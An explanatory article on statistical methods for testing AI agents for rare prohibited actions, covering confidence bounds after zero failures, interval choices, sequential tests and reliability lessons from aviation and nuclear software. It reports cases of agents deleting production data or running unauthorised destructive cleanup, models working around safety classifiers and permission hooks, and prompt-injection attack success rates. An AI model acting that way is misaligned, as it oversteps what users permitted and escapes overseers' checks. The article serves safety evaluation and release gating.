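# Testing AI systems for rare prohibited actions: sample sizes, targeted adversarial tests and zero-tolerance release gates

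## Rare prohibited actions and the question a release decision asks

A prohibited action is one that an AI system's specification forbids outright, however well the system otherwise performs. The term matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a command line, a database client or a browser. Typical prohibited actions for an agent include deleting production data without approval and using credentials without permission. Developers test for such actions before release, but with far fewer queries than the system will handle afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day for deployed models. An action too rare to appear in the tests can therefore still happen every week after release.

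On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment (a copy for trying out changes) when it hit a problem with credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. The access token it used had much broader permissions than its purpose required. The deletion required no confirmation, and the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.

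An incident like this is a single case, and calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable runs that ended without a deletion. OpenAI comes closer to a rate in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). It simulated its own staff using GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent and graded the results for severity. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The highest rate in the chart is 0.00251, about a quarter of a percent of real coding tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported. OpenAI calls the absolute rates low, though a million tasks at that rate would include about 2,500 such actions.

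### Terms

A **run** is one episode of the system on one task, from start state to end. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, records whether the prohibited action occurred in each run. A list of forbidden commands may not be enough to decide this. In one case from the GPT-5.6 card, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, substituted three others without asking and ran destructive cleanup on those. The same cleanup would have been acceptable on the right machines, so a grader has to check what the user authorised as well as the command.

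The **deployment distribution** is the mix of tasks, users and conditions the system will meet in use. The **failure rate**, p, is the probability that a run drawn from that distribution contains the prohibited action. **Exposure**, N, is the number of runs the system will make in use over a stated period.

A failure rate is always measured over some distribution of prompts, and choosing that distribution is much of the work. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to define a mathematical space of prompts with known probabilities, then estimate how often severe behaviour occurs under that artificial distribution. Their result applies to customers' traffic only as far as the constructed prompts resemble it. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI instead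 replays recent real conversations with the new model. Real conversations are a better stand-in for future traffic, though users may behave differently next month, especially once the product changes.

### The database agent and its exposure

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A company has built an agent that administers databases and must never delete production data without recorded approval. The agent will make 1,000,000 runs a month. The project can afford 3,000 test runs at $2 each, or $6,000. Testing at the scale of one month's use would cost $2 million.

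Suppose each run fails with probability p. The expected number of unapproved deletions over N runs is then

Np.

The chance of at least one deletion takes one more step. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs fail independently, all N are clean with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one deletion is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). With p at one in a million and a million runs a month, the company expects one deletion a month on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Roughly 37% of months have no deletions, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

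The expected number of harmful outputs, Np, is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures in a footnote and gives that chance as approximately Np, which is 1. The approximation holds only when Np is far below one. The paper's practical point still holds, because such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average.

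The table applies both formulas to the database agent. Its last column applies the second formula to the 3,000 test runs instead of a month's use.

| Failure rate per run | Expected deletions a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance that 3,000 test runs show one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 3% |
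| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.03% |

The second row is the uncomfortable one. An agent that deletes production data a hundred times a month would still get through the whole test budget without a failure about three times in four. (By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about one in a thousand.)

The expected count Np holds even if the runs are not independent, but the calculated chance of at least one deletion assumes that they are. If one customer's odd configuration causes most of the deletions, they come in clusters, so more months have no deletions and some have many more, for the same long-run average.

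### Units

An agent's rate of prohibited actions depends on whether it is measured per tool call, per run or per month. OpenAI notes that a single agent trajectory can depend on hundreds of tool calls. Suppose the database agent makes 200 calls per run and deletes data in one run per million. That is an average of one deletion per 200 million calls. At a million runs a month, the chance of at least one deletion is 63% in a month and nearly 100% in a year, with twelve deletions expected over the year. A vendor could quote the per-call rate and a worried customer the yearly figure, and both would be correct.

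Published figures use many such units. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give rates per 100,000 conversation turns in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's replay method. The GPT-5.6 simulation graded only the final turn of each replayed coding session, so its quarter of a percent is not quite a rate per complete task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission hooks, or launched helper agents with permission checks off. If a completion is one model response and a run contains 200 of them, a rate at that ceiling would mean about 2% of runs include such an act, assuming the acts occur independently.

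Whether failures are counted per attempt or per scenario can change which system looks safer. Anthropic tested its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Each model faced 2,800 attempts across 14 computer-use scenarios. Attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower failure rate per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%) but failed in more scenarios (two of 14 against one). Anthropic attributes the difference in the per-attempt rates to noise, which seems right with counts this small.

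On a separate prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic reports an attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 as 0.1% within one attempt, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. The card lists five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07% per attempt. With that rate as p, the exposure formula 1 − (1 − p)^N also gives 0.7% for 10 attempts and 1.0% for 15.

The run is the sensible unit for the database agent because the company pays for tests by the run and counts its monthly use in runs.

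### How often, and whether at all

People discussing a test result tend to confuse how often the prohibited action will happen in use with whether anyone can find a condition that produces it. A single example is enough to settle the second question, but the answer to the first is a number.

In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects in a program so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which aims at confidence that the program is reliable. Operational testers must draw their test cases at random from the operational profile, the older name for the deployment distribution. Debug testers tend to ignore this requirement, since they don't need random cases to find defects. Neither kind of testing can prove that a program has no faults unless it is exhaustive, as Bertolino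 and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*.

OpenAI makes much the same division for language models, using its replay method to predict frequencies and adversarial tests for situations that are very unlikely to arise in traffic. The replay method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, or five in a million. OpenAI also warns that a million-sample run is unlikely to catch a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of catching it, calculated with the exposure formula, is just under 10%.

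The two questions can have very different answers for the same model. After Claude models took harmful actions during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic judged the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack. It then tested newer models in a simulation of one of the scenarios. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". Both findings can be true because those rates apply only within a scenario that Anthropic expects to be rare in ordinary use.

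To get from one answer to the other, testers also need to know how common the condition is in use. Suppose they find that the database agent deletes production data in 1 of 20 runs when a backup has failed halfway, and never otherwise. With this result, the company should expect 500 deletions a month if one production run in 100 meets that condition, but only one every two months if one run in 100,000 does.

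For a language model, the useful question is whether a tester with a stated budget can find a realistic condition in which the prohibited action occurs. Asking whether the action could ever occur is less useful because the answer is almost always yes: a model that picks its words by unrestricted random sampling gives nearly every possible output at least a tiny probability.

A release decision is mainly about how often the system will take prohibited actions in use, because that is when the harm happens. Searching for the conditions that trigger these actions also matters, because developers can fix the failures testers find. If attackers can choose the conditions, a failure that was rare in ordinary traffic may become common once someone learns how to trigger it.

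### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because the task that triggers it is rare, or because the system seldom fails even when given that task. Angell and colleagues call these two axes of safety evaluation the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs for a given query, and they criticize existing work for focusing mostly on the first.

They demonstrated the second by giving five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get round a model's safety training). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took its single most likely output. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each of the same requests, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

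*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the opposite extreme. Its models always output the most likely next token, so a given input either always triggers the event or never does, and the event is rare only because the inputs that trigger it are rarely drawn. The probabilities studied range from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion.

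Jones and colleagues join the two with what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output for one fixed query shows the behaviour. If the queries in use have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

When the queries are drawn independently from the deployment distribution, this averages out to the earlier formula, with p as the mean elicitation probability. A month's expected damage therefore depends only on that mean.

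How hard a failure is to find by testing depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. Two versions of the database agent could both have a failure rate of one in a million. Version A deletes production data every time it meets one peculiar task, which makes up a millionth of its work. Version B has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the data on any task. Repeating ordinary tasks thousands of times will never expose version A, but a tester who guesses the peculiar task needs only one run. Because no particular task triggers version B's failure, exposing it would take a very large number of runs or some way of making the bad output more likely. Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a query can shift its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and an agent's tools add further variation through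 network responses and temporary faults.

Evaluators have taken four approaches to answering a question about a million runs when they can test only about 3,000. Some count the runs without a prohibited action and report the upper bound on the failure rate that this count supports. Others argue that no practical number of runs can establish rates as low as the ones that matter, so they add evidence from outside the tests, such as limits on what the agent's permissions allow. A third group deliberately samples in a way that makes failures more common, then corrects for this when estimating the rate. The fourth searches for failures under conditions chosen to provoke them and blocks release if it finds any.

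## Counting clean runs: the confidence bound after zero failures

The most direct way to learn how often an agent takes a prohibited action is to sample runs at random from its deployment distribution, count the failures and calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If the company behind the database agent can accept one unapproved deletion in 10,000 runs, it can compare that rate directly with the upper bound to see whether its tests support a release.

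Counting can also find failures that the tester did not anticipate. A random sample includes each kind of task about as often as it arises in use, so a fault that spoils one run in 500 has a 99.8% chance of appearing in 3,000 runs, even if nobody on the team has considered it. Someone who writes hazardous scenarios by hand will mostly find the kinds of failure they had in mind. Counting doesn't require the tester to know why the agent fails or to have access to the model's internals. The method does assume that the runs are independent, that they come from the deployment distribution and that the grader misses nothing, and a clean record is weaker evidence when any of these is false.

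Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disputes some critics' view that clean results on safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur measures their worth with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the harm rate is high divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. That result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, however, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

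Kaur adds that at the 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. A 1% rate predicts about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one also points towards the lower rate.

### From a clean record to a bound

The chance that n independent runs are all clean, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as p grows. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean record becomes just improbable enough to rule that rate out. For an error level α (0.05 for 95% confidence), it is the value of p that solves

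(1 − p)^n = α.

Solving for p gives the bound from a given number of clean runs, p = 1 − α^(1/n). Taking logarithms instead gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out a given rate:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of one in a thousand, the company divides ln 0.05 (−2.9957) by ln 0.999 (−0.0010005) and gets 2,994.2, so it needs 2,995 clean runs.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about −ln α divided by n. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, −ln 0.01 is 4.605 and the bound is about 4.6/n.

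The rule came into use through medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 paper by Louis and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for more than 30 patients. With 30 patients it gives a bound of 10%, compared with 9.5% from the full formula, and with 3,000 patients the two bounds are within a fifth of a percent of each other.

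| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more runs, but ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The runs required in the lower rows therefore soon exceed an ordinary project's budget.

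The database agent's 3,000 test runs are just enough for the second row. If all are clean, the exact 95% bound is 0.000998, so there could still be 998 unapproved deletions a month.

Public benchmarks are mostly smaller. Kaur calculates that no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight suites in the same review has 2,100 items, enough for a bound of one in 701. A model that gives harmful answers at a true rate of 0.1% would still produce none on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

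### The textbook interval at zero failures

Many evaluators learned a different formula. If p̂ is the observed share of failures, the standard 95% interval runs from

p̂ − 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) to p̂ + 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the expression under the square root is zero and both ends of the interval are zero, whether there were three clean runs or three million. This happens because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and a sample without failures has no variation.

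The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used the formula to calculate error bars for language models' scores on a 20-question test of tool use. Some of the error bars had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The problem remains after a failure or two. Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the standard 95% interval for a true rate of 0.005. It falls from 94.5% with 591 observations to 79.2% with 592. Coverage falls because, with the extra observation, the interval after exactly one failure ends at 0.004997, just below the true rate. The interval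 therefore misses the true rate in every sample with exactly one failure, which is about 15% of samples.

The database agent is a similar case. If its true failure rate is one in a thousand, the standard interval from 3,000 runs misses that rate when there are zero or one failures, so the interval's coverage is about 80%.

Bowyer and colleagues found a milder shortfall in their simulations, where nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were close to zero. They also consider the standard method adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. This is reasonable for accuracy scores, but when failures are rare, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the expected number of failures, and thousands of runs may contain only two or three.

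### Limits for the same 3,000 clean runs

Statisticians have proposed many replacements for the standard interval, and their upper limits differ even when the record is identical.

| Method | Upper limit after 3,000 clean runs | Deletions a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal interval | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys prior, one-sided | 0.00064 | 640 |
| Uniform prior, one-sided | 0.00100 | 998 |
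| Exact binomial, one-sided | 0.00100 | 998 |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 0.00123 | 1,229 |
| Wilson, two-sided | 0.00128 | 1,279 |
| Agresti-Coull, two-sided | 0.00154 | 1,543 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing x or fewer failures equals α/2. When x is zero, this is the equation derived above with 0.025 in place of 0.05. The interval halves α because the lower limit could be too high or the upper limit too low. After a clean record the lower limit is zero and cannot be too high, so a release decision can put the whole 5% on the upper side. The exact one-sided bound does this, which is the only reason it is smaller than the Clopper-Pearson upper limit.

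Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell-curve approximation but calculates the uncertainty from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. At zero failures its upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96, as in the standard formula. Wilson's limit is not always more cautious than Clopper-Pearson's after a clean record, although it is larger in the table. A one-sided version, with z at 1.645, gives 0.00090. An agent with that failure rate would produce 3,000 clean runs 6.7% of the time, which exceeds the nominal 5% error.

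Agresti and Coull's method adds roughly two failures and two clean runs to the record, then applies the standard formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favours this method because it is intuitive and has high coverage. In the paper's simulations, the method's coverage never fell below 92.5%. Wilson's fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations, and Clopper-Pearson's almost always exceeded 95%.

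The two remaining limits are Bayesian. They start from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the failure rate before the test. A convenient family of priors is Beta(a, b), which Winkler and colleagues interpret as equivalent to having already seen a + b runs, a of them failures. After r failures in n new runs, the prior becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The upper limit is the value below which 95% of this updated distribution lies.

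A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 3,000 clean runs, its 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3001), almost identical to the exact bound. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and near 1. Clean runs remove the weight near 1 but leave the extra weight near 0, which reduces the upper limit to 0.00064. An agent with that failure rate would complete 3,000 runs without a failure about 15% of the time.

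Brown and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the two-sided Jeffreys interval. Its coverage drops sharply when the true failure rate is close to zero, because the upper limit after zero failures is too small. They replaced that limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

For a clean record on a prohibited action, the exact one-sided bound is a better choice than an approximate method, because its error rate never exceeds the stated level, whatever the true failure rate, and it takes one line to calculate. Published advice mostly favours the approximate methods. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40 and Agresti-Coull for larger ones, and call the exact Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must never fall below the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval.

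The choice of formula matters much less than the number of runs. The highest nonzero limit in the table is about 2.4 times the lowest, but if the company could tolerate only one deletion a month, even the lowest would be 640 times too high.

### Confidence and credible bounds

A 95% confidence bound describes the testing procedure. For the database agent, it means that if the true failure rate were 0.000998 or higher, 3,000 runs would all come out clean at most 5% of the time. A 95% credible bound, the Bayesian counterpart, means that given the prior and the results, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often read confidence bounds as if they were credible bounds.

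Suppose the company tests 100 candidate agents, of which 90 delete data once in every thousand runs and 10 never do. After 3,000 runs each, four or five of the bad agents will have clean records by luck, as will all 10 of the good ones. Nearly a third of the clean records therefore belong to agents that would delete data 1,000 times a month. The confidence procedure works as intended, since it is wrong about only 5% of the bad agents, but the chance that an agent with a clean record has a rate below the bound is about 69%, not 95%.

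A credible bound addresses the question a manager is more likely to ask, but it requires choosing a prior. Winkler and colleagues show how much that choice matters with an example from the 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. Priors that statisticians describe as noninformative give 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

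Winkler and colleagues think these priors are unrealistic because their symmetry puts half the probability on failure rates above 50%. They prefer priors based on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they choose a prior whose mean equals the old agent's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the 95% limit after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

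The same approach could make the database agent look far safer. Suppose an earlier version's record justified a Beta(1, 99,999) prior, equivalent to one failure in 100,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% limit would be about 29 deletions a month instead of 998. The new tests would have little effect on that figure because they add only 3% to the runs already built into the prior. The case for release would depend on whether the old version's record applies to the new one, which the test runs can barely check.

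Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious bound as an input to another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound, which is deliberately high, as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% given by a mean estimate based on all the available information. The same error could occur with a monitor that watches an agent for unapproved deletions. If the monitor has never raised a false alarm, assuming the highest false-alarm rate consistent with its record will make a real alarm look less credible than it is.

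For the same reason, 998 deletions a month is an upper limit and should not go into a budget as the expected number. After 3,000 clean runs, the expected number is about 333 a month under a uniform prior and about 167 under the Jeffreys prior. With no failures observed, that factor of two comes entirely from the choice of prior.

### Plans that allow a failure

A test plan can permit a small number of failures and still establish the same bound. The tester solves for the rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer equals 5%. With one failure allowed, the equation is

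(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np)(1 + np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 4.74. If two failures are allowed, the value of np is 6.30. A plan that allows one failure therefore needs about 4.74/p runs, and a plan that allows two needs about 6.30/p, compared with 3/p for a plan that allows none.

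To show that the database agent fails less than once in a thousand runs, the company would need about 4,740 runs if it allows one failure and 6,300 if it allows two. These larger tests are less likely to reject a good agent because of one unlucky run. If the company is limited to 3,000 runs, one failure raises the upper bound to 0.00158 and two raise it to 0.00210.

The company has to choose the number of permitted failures before it starts. Suppose it plans on 2,995 clean runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 runs, the number required when one failure is permitted. Under this approach, an agent that deletes data exactly once per thousand runs has a 7.6% chance of passing, compared with 5% under either plan alone. If the company would also extend to the two-failure plan, the chance is 9.4%. With no limit on extensions, such an agent would eventually pass.

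Kaur recommends that laboratories register their sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, which would make this kind of extension visible.

### Looking at results early

In a zero-failure plan, testers can check results as they arrive without invalidating the bound. If a failure appears at run 400, the agent has failed the plan and the company doesn't have to pay for the remaining runs. If the budget runs out after 1,500 runs with no failures, the company can report the bound for 1,500 runs, which is about 0.002.

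Testers can safely stop early on a clean record. The bound falls below the true failure rate p only if the agent completes about 3/p runs without a failure, and the chance of that is 5% no matter how often testers check the results along the way.

Checking results before a test ends causes problems if the agent gets another chance after a failure, for example because developers extend or restart the test. Suppose developers respond to a failure with a fix that does nothing, then start a new count of 2,995 runs. An agent with a failure rate of one in a thousand has a 9.7% chance of passing at least one of two such tests, and a 22.6% chance of passing at least one of five.

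A sequential test lets the company check the results after every run and keep testing after a failure. The best-known version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, uses the same kind of likelihood ratio that Kaur applies to clean benchmarks. The company first chooses two failure rates, say one in 1,000 as unacceptable and one in 10,000 as clearly acceptable. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, a reduction of about 0.09%, and each failure multiplies it by 10. The company releases the agent if the ratio falls to 0.05.

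An agent that fails at least once per thousand runs has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level, even if the company checks after each run and never sets an end date. The company can also set an upper level, such as 20, at which it stops testing and blocks the release. Two failures in the first 1,700 runs would be enough to reach it.

This freedom requires extra runs. An agent with no failures needs 3,327 runs to reach 0.05, 332 more than under the fixed plan. One failure raises the requirement to about 5,900, compared with 4,740 for a plan that allowed one failure from the start. With a budget of 3,000 runs, the database company cannot complete this sequential test even if every run is clean, so the fixed zero-failure plan suits it better.

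### Rare harmful outputs from language models

Calculating an exact bound requires the number of runs and the number of failures, but developers seldom publish both. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from frontier model developers and found only one binary harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes these counts, the unit they refer to and the upper bound, among other items.

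*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts, for individual prompts, a number of samples that a model will probably produce before its first unsafe one. The paper suggests using these predictions to set usage limits and to flag risky prompts for stronger checks.

An agent that fails once per thousand runs will go 1,000 runs on average before its first failure, but it has about a 5% chance of failing within the first 51. A company that wanted 95% assurance of no deletions could let this agent run only 51 times.

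Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied Clopper-Pearson intervals to repeated answers from a model given one fixed prompt. They identified two shortcomings. First, when harmful answers are rare, sampling usually finds none, so the lower limit stays at zero even if the model can produce them. Second, both limits hold only with a stated confidence, so either may be wrong. In one of their examples, the interval jumped abruptly each time a harmful answer appeared.

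Their alternative gives a certain lower bound on the probability of harm, for a given definition of harm. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues treat an answer as harmful if any opening portion of it is harmful. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because unexplored branches can only add to the total.

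The tree is far too large to explore fully, so the search favours branches that look promising. The researchers average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful answers and 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the averages as a direction associated with harm. They then extend the branches that have a high probability and activations pointing in that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search will find less, but the lower bound will still be valid.

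For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 0.049 for their probability. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the tree search showed that the probability was at least six in ten million. For a request to Phi-4, the bounds were no higher than about three in 100 trillion.

The comparison with sampling is somewhat uneven, because the reported upper limits imply that sampling produced only 11 to 95 complete answers on that budget, too few to be expected to contain a one-in-a-million event. The search still did something that would have taken sampling far more computation, since an output with a probability of six in ten million appears on average once in about 1.7 million answers.

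A lower bound of this kind can justify blocking a model if it exceeds the tolerance, but it cannot justify releasing one, because the true rate may be far higher than the total found in the part of the tree that the search reached. The guarantee also depends on the grader, which in several of the experiments was a list of three forbidden terms. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work, so their figures do not yet describe a failure rate in deployment. The database agent would be harder to test this way, because its tree would have to branch on every possible reply from the database and other tools, and the model assigns no probabilities to those replies.

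## The case that testing alone cannot show very low rates

Decades ago, engineers building software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the problem that showing a lower failure rate takes more failure-free test runs. Their requirements specified rates far too low for testing to demonstrate, and some of them concluded that tests could never supply most of the evidence for such a rate.

### Software for aircraft and reactors

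In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the usual target for life-critical systems, a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Running one copy until it failed would therefore take about 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that a project can rarely test more than ten.

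These figures are optimistic. They allow for only one observed failure, which gives a very rough estimate of the rate. They also assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it changed during a mission, testers would have to measure it separately at each stage.

Developers usually fix the faults they find, so a program fails less often as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that decline and extrapolates it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the one-in-a-billion target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years.

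They saw two options, to relax the requirement or to give up measuring whether a system meets it, and liked neither.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered evidence other than testing, such as redundant components and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence supported only limited claims. Together they supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. When they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, and its counterpart in a proposed new reactor no more than once in a billion.

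Some readers took the 1993 paper to mean that no evidence could support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any such limit. They say that what can be supported depends on the system, how much testing its developers can do and what they know about similar systems. They also disagree with people who cite the paper to defend certification without any figure. If the evidence gives only limited confidence in a flight control system, they think assessors should say so, and whether to fly it then becomes a decision about acceptable risk.

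### Miles for a driverless car

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show how safe they are compared with human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the test miles needed to support three kinds of claim about each rate at 95% confidence.

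| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if testers see no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the zero-failure formula. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion miles in about 518 years. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Test driving can therefore provide some evidence about crashes within a reasonable time, but very little about deaths.

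The last row takes about 40 times as many miles as the first because testers must distinguish two similar rates. The same ratio applies to the database agent. If the human administrators it replaces make one unapproved deletion per million tasks, showing that the agent is 20% better, at the same confidence and power, would take about 124 million runs and cost $247 million.

### What the database agent's target would cost

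By the rule of three, showing that the agent makes at most one unapproved deletion in a given period takes about three times as many clean test runs as the agent will make in use over that period. At a million runs a month and $2 per test run, the testing would cost the company the following amounts.

| Deletions the company will tolerate | Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Cost |
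|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a month | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $6,000 |
| 100 a month | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $60,000 |
| 10 a month | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $600,000 |
| 1 a month | 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | $6 million |
| 1 a year | 1 in 12 million | 36 million | $72 million |
| 1 in ten years | 1 in 120 million | 359 million | $719 million |

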